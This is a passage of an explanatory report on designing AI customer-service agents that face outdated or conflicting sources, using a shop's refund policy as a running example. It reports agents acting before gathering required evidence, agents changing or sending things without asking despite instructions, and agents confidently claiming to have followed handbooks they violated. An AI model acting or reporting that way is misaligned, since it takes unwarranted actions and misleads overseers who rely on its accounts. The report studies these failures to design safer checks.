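Some old pages are still correct for some readers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish answers that no longer work from those that still work with an older version of a program. For the second kind, software documentation can keep a separate set of pages for each version and show the version number on every page. An agent then has to find out which version the user has before it searches. The shop's old policy is similar, since it applied to purchases made before June 2026.

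A link from an old version to its replacement should include the date the old version stopped applying, but the current page should leave out the old value. Yadav gave a small model the current values of 130 facts, and it answered 95.4% of questions correctly. When the text also contained the old values, in the form "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6%. The shop can write that its policy replaces the February 2021 version without mentioning the old figure of 60 days.

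If the shop runs the forum, a moderator should edit the first post of an outdated thread before locking the thread, and put a sentence such as "This rule ended on 31 May 2026" directly beside the mention of 60 days, with a link to the policy. Locking alone prevents new replies from making the thread look recent, but it leaves the wrong rule in place and stops users from correcting it.

Press releases are also awkward to retire, because they accurately record what an organisation announced on a particular day. In a reply to a reader, Di Tunno reports that AI tools have taken figures from old releases, particularly after the main guidance had changed. The department applies the same retirement criteria to press releases.

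To stop more pages from becoming outdated, the department is testing a plan to review certain guidance at least every six months. A box on each page shows that somebody has reviewed it and when the next review is due. Everyone in the user research said the box made them more likely to trust the page, but Di Tunno and Starr do not report whether the box affects AI answers. Their only evidence on AI is that Microsoft's Copilot gave a more accurate answer about the energy rating a holiday home needs after the department published a page listing the relevant rules. Copilot might have improved for other reasons, and the department plans to track AI answers more systematically.

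The shop can't edit or redirect pages on other people's forums and blogs. It can ask the owners for a correction or post a reply with the date the rule ended, but it will never find every copy.

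## Ranking sources by authority and settling disagreements

Copies of the old 60-day rule will stay online whatever the shop does, so its agent will keep finding conflicting pages. To choose between them, the agent needs to know which source is authoritative on the customer's question.

A source's authority depends on the question. A shop decides how long its customers have to return goods, so its policy page settles the refund window, even if many forum posts contradict it. But suppose a kettle sold by the shop starts to leak after a few months, and neither the shop nor the manufacturer has published anything about it. A forum thread in which thirty owners describe the same leak is then the best source available.

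A single score for each website misses this difference. *AuthorityBench* (2026) has language models rate a domain from 0 to 9 for qualities such as credibility, official certification and public recognition, regardless of the question. A general ranking of source types has the same weakness. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) ranks official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs. That order may suit a medical question, but in the refund case it would rank the shop's own policy, a corporate communication, below a newspaper article that mentioned the 60 days in 2022.

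### A strict order and a weighted score

For the refund window, the shop could use this order of precedence:

1. The version of the official refund policy in force on the date of purchase
2. Other pages on the shop's website, such as help articles
3. News articles and professional reviews
4. Forum posts and personal blogs

Consumer law stands above the whole list, because a shop can't use its policy to take away a legal right.

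In a strict order, the agent uses the highest-ranked source that answers the question and ignores the rest. The November blog post then has no influence, however recent it is and however many other posts agree with it. If the agent can't open the policy page, the shop should have it pass the request to a staff member instead of moving down the list. Otherwise, the agent could rely on the forum post when the page is down for a few minutes of maintenance.

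A weighted score instead treats authority as one quality among several. The combined score for similarity and recency from the previous section ranked the blog post first, with 0.87 to the policy's 0.76. Authority can be added to it like this:

**new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × authority**

Here, authority is 1 for the official policy and 0 for the two posts. The table's last column shows what would happen in June 2029 if the policy had not changed and another blogger had repeated the old rule a month earlier.

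| Page | December 2026 | June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Official policy | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Latest blog post | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Forum post | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The weighted score gives the right result in 2026 but the wrong one in 2029, because by then the policy has lost most of its recency bonus, while the new repost still has nearly all of its own. Raising the weight of authority to a third would prevent this, because no page without authority could then outrank the policy in this search. But the score would then behave like a strict order, and a strict order is easier to explain and audit than a weighted score.

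A weighted score is more useful than a strict order when no source can settle the question. For the leaking kettle, the agent has to compare forum threads by how recent and detailed they are, and a strict order would rank them all equally.

### When the official page is out of date

A strict ranking fails when its top source is wrong. Suppose the shop announced on its website on 10 November 2026 that customers had until the end of January to return anything bought since 15 October, but nobody updated the policy page. The customer in the refund case bought the item in late October. An agent that follows the ranking above would refuse a refund that the shop has publicly offered.

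Such gaps are common enough to plan for. The outdated charity fees in the GOV.UK case and the advice in Amazon's internal wiki both came from official pages.

Sorting official and unofficial pages together by date would find the November notice, but it would also bring back the blog post. A better rule is that a newer source prevails only if its publisher has the power to change the rule. The shop's notice can therefore override the shop's policy page, and a blog post can override neither. The agent's software can apply this in four steps:

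1. Keep only sources whose publisher can set the rule.
2. Remove any that did not apply on the date of purchase.
3. If the remaining sources agree, or one expressly makes an exception to another, apply the result.
4. Otherwise, make no payment and no refusal, and ask the policy's owner.

The last step is necessary because records often contain no hint of which version is current. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on building customer-service agents from a business's handbooks, emails and transcripts. The instructions for writing these records banned phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance" to make them realistic, since people in real companies announce a decision without saying what it replaces. A re-ranker that looks for explicit wording about replacement would find nothing in such files.

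In some tasks, a simulated client knew answers that were missing from the records. In one retail task, the client could settle six points on which documents disagreed, including where refunds go, but only if the developer asked. Across the tasks with a client, agents whose developers never asked a question averaged 0.16 out of 1, and those whose developers asked four or more averaged 0.50. The developers that asked more may also have been better in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

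Most developers asked the client very little, and these conversations made up 0.3% of their tool calls. One developer searched three times for a memo that the records cited and described the gap as "inherent to the task". It delivered its agent without the missing figure, which it could have gotten by asking the client one question.

The shop can do much of this work before launch. For each question the agent may handle, an employee can collect every official page that answers it and send any disagreements to the head of customer service. The owner should then correct the pages as well as answer the employee, or the agent will find the same conflict again.

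### Recognising why sources disagree

Two pages can appear to disagree when they answer different questions. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five categories, each with its own appropriate response. The shop examples in the table are invented.

| Relation between the sources | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two pages give 30 days | Answer directly |
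| Complementary | 30 days for refunds, 60 for exchanges | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions | Reviewers disagree about whether 30 days is fair | Report the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | Forum post gives 60 days, policy gives 30 | Use the current answer |
| Misinformation | A blogger invents a 90-day rule | Disregard the false claim |

Snippets make these categories harder to tell apart. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota first came, the snippets gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of company divisions and the release of early cars. An agent should therefore open both pages before deciding that one is wrong.

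The researchers gathered search results for 458 queries, either from Google or from an existing collection, and expert annotators labelled each set of results. The annotators found outdated information in 62 cases and misinformation in 5. These proportions reflect how the researchers chose the queries, so they don't show how common each problem is on the web.

Five models named the right category for between 53% and 65% of the queries. Having a model name the category before answering raised the share of appropriate responses by 9 percentage points on average. Little of that gain came from queries with outdated pages, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most detailed results. Its share of appropriate responses rose from 36% to 73% for conflicting opinions, but only from 74% to 76% for outdated information and misinformation, which the paper counts together. When the researchers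 told the model the correct category, it still reached only 80%.

When given outdated pages, the model often made the mistake of hedging, by listing several possible answers or expressing doubt. An agent can't base a payment on "30 or 60 days", so its software should treat a hedged answer as an unresolved conflict.

### Whether models act on their own judgement of a source

Models already have a rough ranking of sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attributed conflicting claims to different kinds of source and found that, across the models, governments ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. That order seems sensible, but a model may not use the better source even when it can recognize it.

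For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as the New York Times, Reddit and fan fiction. They gave each document a matching web address and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. When a New York Times article and a Reddit post gave slightly different figures, GPT-4o failed to give the newspaper's figure in 34% of cases. o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, failed in 5%. All the models relied on Reddit more than on the other weak sources, so an old forum thread about a shop could mislead them.

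The models did much worse when the weak source was the only relevant one. They should have said they didn't know, but GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated claims from fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan or unattributed texts at least 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the source. A refund agent that opens only the forum post is in much the same position.

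The models failed despite being able to judge the sources. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified fan fiction as creative writing that called for caution, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Ahdritz and Kleiman did not test outdated documents, but they expected them to be harder to discard than plainly untrustworthy ones.

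### Outdated, republished and invented pages together

Hu and colleagues tested newer models on more realistic mixtures with their 144 questions, a benchmark called TREKBench-Ctrl. The documents for each question always include the right evidence, so the model can't fail because the search missed it. The other documents are distractors of four kinds. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, they include:

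- an outdated page that describes a tie which a later award has broken;
- an off-target page that names the performer with the most wins, leaving out engineers;
- a republished page that repeats the old tie under a new date;
- an invented page that credits somebody with six wins.

The November blog post in the refund case resembles the republished page.

When given only the right evidence, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy with distractors added, both when it answered directly and when it used three methods meant to help.

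| Distractors | Direct answer | Re-ranking | Filtering | Structured comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Up to 10 outdated and 10 off-target pages | 55.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Up to 10 of those, plus 5 republished and 5 invented pages | 43.1% | 40.3% | 57.6% | 35.4% |
| The same pages with all addresses hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 34.7% |

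The kind of distractor mattered more than the number. In a separate check on 64 questions, raising the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference.

The results with hidden addresses need some caution, because a reader who can't see where a page comes from may be unable to recognise a convincing fabrication. Two annotators could still identify the right answer in all 30 questions they checked, but they didn't check the other 114.

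Re-ranking multiplied each document's relevance by its recency and kept the ten highest-scoring documents. It never helped GPT-5.4-mini, probably because republished pages score well on both measures.

In structured comparison, the model extracted the answer and supporting passage from every document, then compared these records. This lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 35.4% on the third mixture, possibly because the extraction prompt did not request an address or date for each record. The model may therefore have had to compare claims without knowing where they came from. A builder who uses this method should have ordinary software attach the address and date to every record.

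Filtering worked best. A first call to the model chose which documents to keep, and a second call answered from those. On the third mixture, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 14.5 points and that of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by 15.9. The filtering prompt told the model to remove untrustworthy information, while the prompt for direct answers did not mention trust, so some of the gain may come simply from that instruction.

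However, filtering lowered both models' accuracy on the mixture of outdated and off-target pages, none of which were fake. The third mixture was also easy to filter, because the researchers deliberately gave the republished and invented pages suspicious addresses, with names such as "totally-real-news". Ordinary blogs don't have such addresses, so the gain of about 9 points with hidden addresses is probably a better guide to how well filtering would work against a post like the one from November.

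Filtering seems to have hurt a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, although the paper's figures conflict. The model scored 34.8% on the third mixture without filtering. With filtering, one table gives its score as 19.8% and another as 41.4%. Both filtered scores fit 24 correct answers, out of 121 questions for the lower score and 58 for the higher. The higher score therefore appears to leave out 63 questions, probably because the model gave no usable answer to them. If so, filtering mostly made the model fail to answer, rather than rely on more false pages. The shop can tolerate this as long as its software sends unanswered requests to a person.

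### How much models rely on dates and addresses

Hu and colleagues tested what the models relied on by swapping labels between documents while leaving the text unchanged. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses of the correct and fake documents lowered it by 23.6 points, because the models relied much less on correct pages that now had suspicious addresses and more on fake pages that now had respectable ones.

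The models may still have been right to consider the labels. A careful person also trusts a claim more when it comes from a reputable site, and would do worse if someone secretly swapped the addresses. The prompt for direct answers included an instruction to use the documents' dates to find the latest value, so part of the 7.3-point drop may come from following that instruction.

Labels need protection because a wrong label can do more damage than a missing one. Addresses are fairly easy to protect. The software that fetched a page has the page's address and can pass it to the model separately from the text. It should not take the label from the text, since anyone can write "from the shop's official policy" at the top of a blog post. Dates are harder to protect because they usually come from the publisher, who can put any date on a republished article.

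### Domain lists, source maps and developers' rules

The simplest control is to restrict searches to a list of allowed domains, which developers can do in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's search tools. If the list had contained only the shop's domain, the agent's search in the refund case would not have returned the forum post or the blog post.

A list of approved domains would still let through the shop's own outdated pages. Listing a domain also usually includes its subdomains, so if the shop hosts a customer forum on one of them, the agent will treat customers' posts as coming from an approved source.

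The same list would block the thread about the leaking kettle. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent two search tools. One searches only the official policy pages, and the agent may base refund decisions only on its results. The other searches the open web for help with product problems.

A source map is more precise because it states which source applies to which question. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent that answers live questions about a company's referral programme. Its knowledge base has twelve files, and a map defines what each file covers and which one takes precedence. In a trial, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot. The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't measure the map's effect separately, and the agent could only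 look up information, not change it.

A source map for the shop might look like this.

| Question | Source that decides | Sources that may help | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund window | Official policy and the shop's dated notices | None | Head of customer service |
| Price the customer paid | Order system | Customer's receipt | Finance team |
| Undocumented product fault | None yet | Forum threads, repair reports | Product team |

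Ordinary software should enforce the second column for consequential actions. If the map is only in the prompt, the model may describe the correct order of precedence and then fail to follow it, as Gemini did with its own warning about fan fiction.

The AI developers' published rules for their models cover only part of the problem. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites, but the guidance doesn't cover who sets a particular shop's refund policy. OpenAI's Model Spec gives text from web pages and tools no authority by default, but "authority" there means the power to give the model instructions. The forum post contains no instructions, so a model could follow the Model Spec and still believe the post.

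The grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* has a more useful test. An agent fails if it reaches a confident conclusion from low-authority sources when it has found no authoritative one. The refund agent would fail even if the forum post were right.

### Minority sources and official errors

Ranking sources by authority can lead an agent to reject the only correct source or repeat an official mistake to every customer. An employee might notice that a company's policy page contradicts a recent notice, but an agent that always ranks the policy page higher would keep wrongly refusing customers' requests.

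Models may already prefer some sources to others, even when the builder hasn't ranked them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models preferred popular sources to less popular ones when the two conflicted. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured how the source named beside an item changes a model's preference for it. All twelve models favoured items attributed to Booking.com and marked down items attributed to Reddit and Facebook. A traveller's honest complaint on a forum is therefore at a disadvantage against information from a company that sells the rooms. A strict ranking may make this bias worse.

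The objection is strongest for questions of fact. A manufacturer can only report whether its kettle leaks, and it has a reason to stay silent. Thirty owners reporting the same leak are better evidence than a product page that mentions no fault, so a ranking that always put the manufacturer first would be wrong. The refund window is different because the shop creates the rule by publishing it. A forum user can report that rule correctly but can't change it.

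An outsider may still be the first to notice that an official page is out of date, so the agent should be able to report a claim from a low-authority source without acting on it. If several customers write in one week that the shop accepted returns after 45 days, the agent should tell the policy's owner, because staff may be following a notice that was never posted on the website. In the meantime, the agent can keep applying the published rule to clear cases and escalate any request where the customer disputes it.

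The shop can also use its own records to look for errors in its official sources. In the referral programme, Stoianov and colleagues used a language model to compare 8,680 factual claims in human operators' replies with the knowledge base and customer records. About a quarter lacked full support. Roughly half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and others involved rules missing from the documents. Editors and developers used the findings to revise the documents and tools. A similar comparison could show where the shop's staff apply a rule that isn't on its policy page. It would not show whether the staff or the page is right, since long-serving employees may be remembering a rule that ended years ago.

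## Checking the facts again before the agent acts

Even when the shop has chosen which source is authoritative for each question, its agent can pay a refund without consulting that source. The agent therefore needs another check just before it acts.

A source that is good enough for answering a question may not be good enough for taking an action. An agent can answer a question about the refund window from a copy of the official policy page that is a few hours old, because the shop can still correct a wrong answer. But before the agent calls `issue_refund`, software should check every fact the payment depends on against that fact's system of record, which is the database or service that holds the binding current value.

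### Sorting actions by loss and reversibility

Repeating every lookup before every tool call would make the agent slow and expensive. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The shop might sort its agent's tasks as follows (the amounts are invented).

| Task | Loss if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Requirement |
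|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about refunds | Usually small | Yes, with a correction | Official policy page opened |
| Create a return label | A few dollars | Yes, until the customer uses it | Order found in the order system |
| Refund up to $1,000 | The amount paid | Rarely | Live checks in the tool's code |
| Refund over $1,000 | The amount paid | Rarely | Live checks and staff approval |
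| Delete a customer's account | Order history and trust | No | Agent has no such tool |

If there are too few levels, the software blocks safe actions, but adding too many makes the rules complicated to maintain.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of this kind in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks.

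These levels determine who must approve an action, but an action based on an outdated rule can pass all of them if nobody looks up the current rule. Each consequential action also needs a list of the facts it depends on. For `issue_refund`, the list could be as follows:

| Fact | System of record | Must belong to | How recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed the order | Order system | The logged-in customer | Same conversation |
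| Purchase date | Order system | This order | Any time, since it never changes |
| Refund window and conditions | Policy service | The purchase date | Moment of payment |
| Whether the goods have arrived | Warehouse system | This item | Moment of payment |
| Amount paid and earlier refunds | Order system | This order | Moment of payment |

The policy service here is a small database that stores each version of the refund policy with the dates it applies. It should include dated notices, such as a Christmas extension, or the check will enforce an incomplete policy.

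The third column prevents the agent from relying on a check of the wrong record, a mistake that is easy to overlook in a log. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent has to refund charge C2 but looks up C1. Even if both charges are for $49.99, the lookup doesn't establish the amount of C2 or whether C2 qualifies for a refund.

### How often agents act too early

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. It has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. A program compares the agent's tool calls with a hidden list of the evidence each case requires and checks that the evidence concerns the right person or object.

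The experiment covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools. Each of the ten model-harness combinations attempted every case three times.

In 131 of the cases, the agent had to gather evidence and then take exactly one action. Among runs in which the agent attempted an action, it acted before it had all the required evidence in 37.0 to 66.9%, depending on the combination. When it had all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in 93.2 to 100% of runs, and the tenth in 83.3%.

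An agent that acted early could still be right, because each of these cases had a permissible action that it could find by luck. The standard was also strict, since a case required between six and seven lookups on average and missing one counted as acting early. The cases were synthetic, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents in real shops act early.

Another experiment is closer to the refund case. The researchers took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable, as if the shop's policy service had returned nothing. The three combinations they tested still acted in 23, 20 and 23 of the 43 cases, or about half the time. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record. The missing record did affect the agents, which had acted far more often when it was available.

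Adding a system warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. With the warning, the three combinations acted in 21, 20 and 21 cases. When the requester falsely said that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the numbers fell to 6, 10 and 6. The assurance may have drawn the agents' attention to the gap, but the experiment can't show why the agents acted less often.

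*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that instructions offer limited protection. It gave eleven models office tasks and told them to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. On the ambiguous tasks, the models changed or sent something without asking in 38.8% of runs.

### Putting the check in the tool's code

These results suggest that the check should be in the tool's code as well as in the prompt. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues did not test a tool that blocked early actions. But if an agent often acts before it has the evidence, and a warning makes little difference, a tool that blocks the action until the agent has the evidence should prevent many of the errors.

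For the shop, `issue_refund` could work like this:

1. Take the order number from the model and the customer's identity from the login.
2. Read the order and confirm that it belongs to this customer.
3. Ask the policy service for the version that applies to the purchase date.
4. Compare the refund window with the number of days between the purchase and the customer's request.
5. If the policy requires a return, confirm that the warehouse has received the item.
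6. Pay the refund if nobody has refunded the order already.
7. If any check fails, return the reason and the current values to the model.

In the refund case, the tool would stop at step 4 because 45 days is more than 30. The model might still rely on the forum post, but the tool accepts no refund period from the model, so the 60-day figure can't affect the payment.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested similar checks on simulated airline bookings, where the tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's rules. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The researchers added four short programs that read the database and blocked forbidden changes, and the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs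 gave almost the same gain.

One of those tasks involves a customer who gives false information to get a cancellation. Two older models solved it in all 16 attempts with the checks, but at most once in 16 without them. A code check gives the same protection against a customer who sincerely quotes an outdated forum post.

Stronger models may also benefit. In the same study, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote customer-service policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and checked every proposed tool call against them. Five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checks and none with them. The share of completed tasks did not change significantly when the software also explained each rejection.

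A badly written check can do harm. One of the airline checks, for baggage allowances, blocked 42 changes, only 2 of them correctly. The most useful one blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. In a shop simulation where the tools already enforced their own rules, additional checks brought no improvement. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend either leaving out duplicate checks or building the policy into the tool itself.

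The check can also become outdated. If a programmer had written the number 60 into `issue_refund` in 2022, the tool would now approve every refund that the forum post appears to justify. The tool should read the number from the policy service each time.

The builder must also decide what happens when the check itself fails. When the airline checks failed, they let the original action through, which made sense for an experiment meant to avoid needless blocks. A tool that pays out money should instead hold the request until the check works again.

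### When a fact changes after the check

A correct lookup can become outdated within seconds. Suppose the agent reads at 14:00 that the shop has not refunded an order. An employee refunds it over the phone at 14:01, and the agent refunds it again at 14:02. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Language-model agents are especially prone to acting on outdated information because they read, think and act in separate steps. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that after an agent reads a value, that value stays unchanged in the model's input. The agent keeps treating it as current unless the surrounding software makes the agent read the value again or sends it the change.

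Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and found that 56 had a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with such a step only reduced their number from 55 to 53. Merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts, so that one call did both, was more effective. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

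A database can close the gap with a conditional write, which changes a record only if a stated condition still holds. The shop's instruction would be "mark this order as refunded unless it already is". The database tests the condition and makes the change as a single operation, so the employee and the agent can't both succeed. The software sends the money only after the write succeeds.

Version numbers are a more general method. The database increases a record's version number every time anyone changes the record. If the agent's software read version 17 of the order, it asks the database to write only if the order is still at version 17. After the employee's refund, the order is at version 18, so the database rejects the agent's write.

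*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a user access, with another program changing the record just before the write. An ordinary check followed by a separate write allowed unsafe changes in 45.5% of the scripted trials, the same as no check at all. Version numbers and conditional writes both prevented every unsafe change that the researchers had written conditions for.

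When the other change was harmless, version numbers still stopped the agent in 80% of trials, while conditional writes stopped it in none. In the shop, a new delivery note would raise the order's version number and block a valid refund, even though the note doesn't affect the refund.

However, conditional writes protect only against hazards that someone anticipated. The researchers tried five more hazards that their conditions did not mention, and all five got through. The version check caught three. A builder who isn't sure which facts matter may prefer the version check, even though it blocks some actions unnecessarily.

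The software, rather than the model, should store the version number. When the researchers used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had received. One small model did so in 43.7% of its requests. When the software stored the number, the same test produced no unsafe changes.

One conditional write can't cover facts held in several systems. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, checking permission in a separate service before the write still led to unsafe changes in 9.1% of trials. The shop's refund depends on the order system, the policy service and the warehouse, so the condition should cover the fact most likely to change within seconds, whether somebody has already refunded the order. The refund window changes only every few years, so reading it a moment earlier carries almost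 no risk.

An agent that clicks through websites can't set a condition in a database. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes that, immediately before each click, the agent compare the page with its earlier view of it and pause if anything relevant has changed.

### Facts the agent remembers

The gap between reading a fact and acting on it can also last for months if an agent keeps notes from earlier conversations. Suppose the shop's agent recorded in August that a customer belonged to a membership scheme with a longer refund window. In November, the customer mentions closing the account they used to pay for the membership. Nobody has said that the membership ended, but the agent should no longer rely on its August note.

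*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to *StaleBench*, tested whether models notice such indirect changes. In each of its 400 scenarios, a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one kind, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other, a change to one fact affects another, as when somebody who cycles to work breaks a leg.

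The researchers hid the two remarks in long conversation histories and asked three questions about each scenario. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second was based on the assumption that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that depended on the current situation, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

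The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Newer models may do better, but the pattern in the results matters for anyone who lets an agent act on its memory.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
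| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request that depends on it | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but often answered as if it were still true when the user assumed it was. Customers often make such assumptions, as in "as a member I have 60 days, so please refund this".

CUPMem is the researchers' own memory system. Whenever new information arrives, it looks for older notes that the information might affect, then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the matter as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Of the three types of test, it scored lowest on ordinary requests, which are the closest to an agent's daily work.

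Finding the newer information is not enough either. With LightMem, another memory system, the search returned the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions worded as if the old fact were still true. The answer was still wrong in 99.0% of those cases.

Removing an old note is safer than leaving it beside its replacement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, two models answered all 74 questions correctly when given four statements that included the newest version of a fact. When an outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. The effect may be smaller in practice, because many of the "outdated" statements were true in the real world and the newer ones were invented.

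For consequential actions, the shop can avoid most of this problem by having the agent use its memory only to decide what to look up, and not as the source of the value. The note from August should read "customer mentioned a membership; check the membership system" rather than "customer has 60 days". The tool then reads the membership status at the moment of payment, like any other fact.

### When a check is worth its cost

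A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

**p × L > c**

p is the probability that the agent is relying on a stale source, L is the loss if it acts on that source, and c is the cost of the check. The check is worth its cost when p is greater than c/L. The following results are for the $180 refund and use assumed costs.

| Check | Cost | Worth making if p is above |
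|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | $0.05 | 0.03% |
| Review by an employee | $4.00 | 2.2% |

For 1,000 such requests, the lookups cost $50, so preventing one wrong refund more than covers them. The reviews cost $4,000, so they have to prevent at least 23 wrong refunds to cover their cost.

The shop will probably never be able to confirm that p is below 0.03%. Even if it checked 10,000 decisions and found no stale source, it would be barely 95% confident of that. It should therefore make the lookup for every refund instead of estimating when the lookup is unnecessary.

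The rule's 2.2% threshold is correct only if the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the review prevents half as much loss, and the threshold rises to 4.4%.

The value of each check also depends on the errors that earlier checks have caught. Suppose 3% of requests rest on a stale source. With no earlier check, reviewing a request costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of $5.40. But if the lookup comes first and catches nine out of ten of these errors, only 0.3% of requests are still affected, and the review prevents an expected loss of 54 cents. At that rate, a review is worth its cost only for refunds above about $1,333, so the $1,000 limit in the first table is slightly lower than necessary.

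Some losses don't fit into the formula. Deleting the wrong customer's account has no obvious price, and a stale source often causes the same error for many customers at once. For actions like these, the shop should set a firm rule instead of relying on an average.

### What a person needs to see before approving

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees only the agent's conclusion. An employee who is asked only "Refund $180 under the 60-day policy?" can easily repeat the agent's mistake, much as the Amazon engineer followed advice drawn from an old wiki. For the refund on day 45, the employee needs to see something like this:

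| Item | Shown to the employee |
|---|---|
| Request | $180, 45 days after purchase |
| Agent's source | Forum post, March 2022: 60 days, no return |
| System of record | Policy in force since 1 June 2026: 30 days, return required |
| Other sources | Blog post, November 2026: 60 days |
| Goods | Not received |
| Can the shop undo it? | Not after payment |

This information makes the conflict obvious within seconds. `issue_refund` would already have rejected this request, but the same display is useful for large refunds and when official sources disagree.

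Some evidence supports showing sources and conflicts rather than the agent's reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI system's answers, some of them wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers, as did explanations that contradicted themselves. The participants were answering questions rather than approving payments, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a shop.

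Ordinary software should fill in the display because the agent's own account can be misleading. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that had to follow long company handbooks. In nearly every failed run examined, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated.

Even a good display doesn't help if people stop reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long record of approvals may reflect habit rather than trust, and a company shouldn't treat it as proof that the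 agent no longer needs supervision.

The best remedy is for the agent to ask for confirmation less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. Timing matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2025) used a model of how long people take to find and fix an agent's mistakes to decide when the agent should ask for confirmation during a task. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model minimises time rather than financial loss, so a shop would still have to require confirmation before an expensive step.

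Waiting for approval also lengthens the time between the check and the action. If the agent requests a refund on Friday and an employee approves it on Monday, a colleague may already have paid it. The tool should run all its checks again after the approval.

### The cost of refusals and delays

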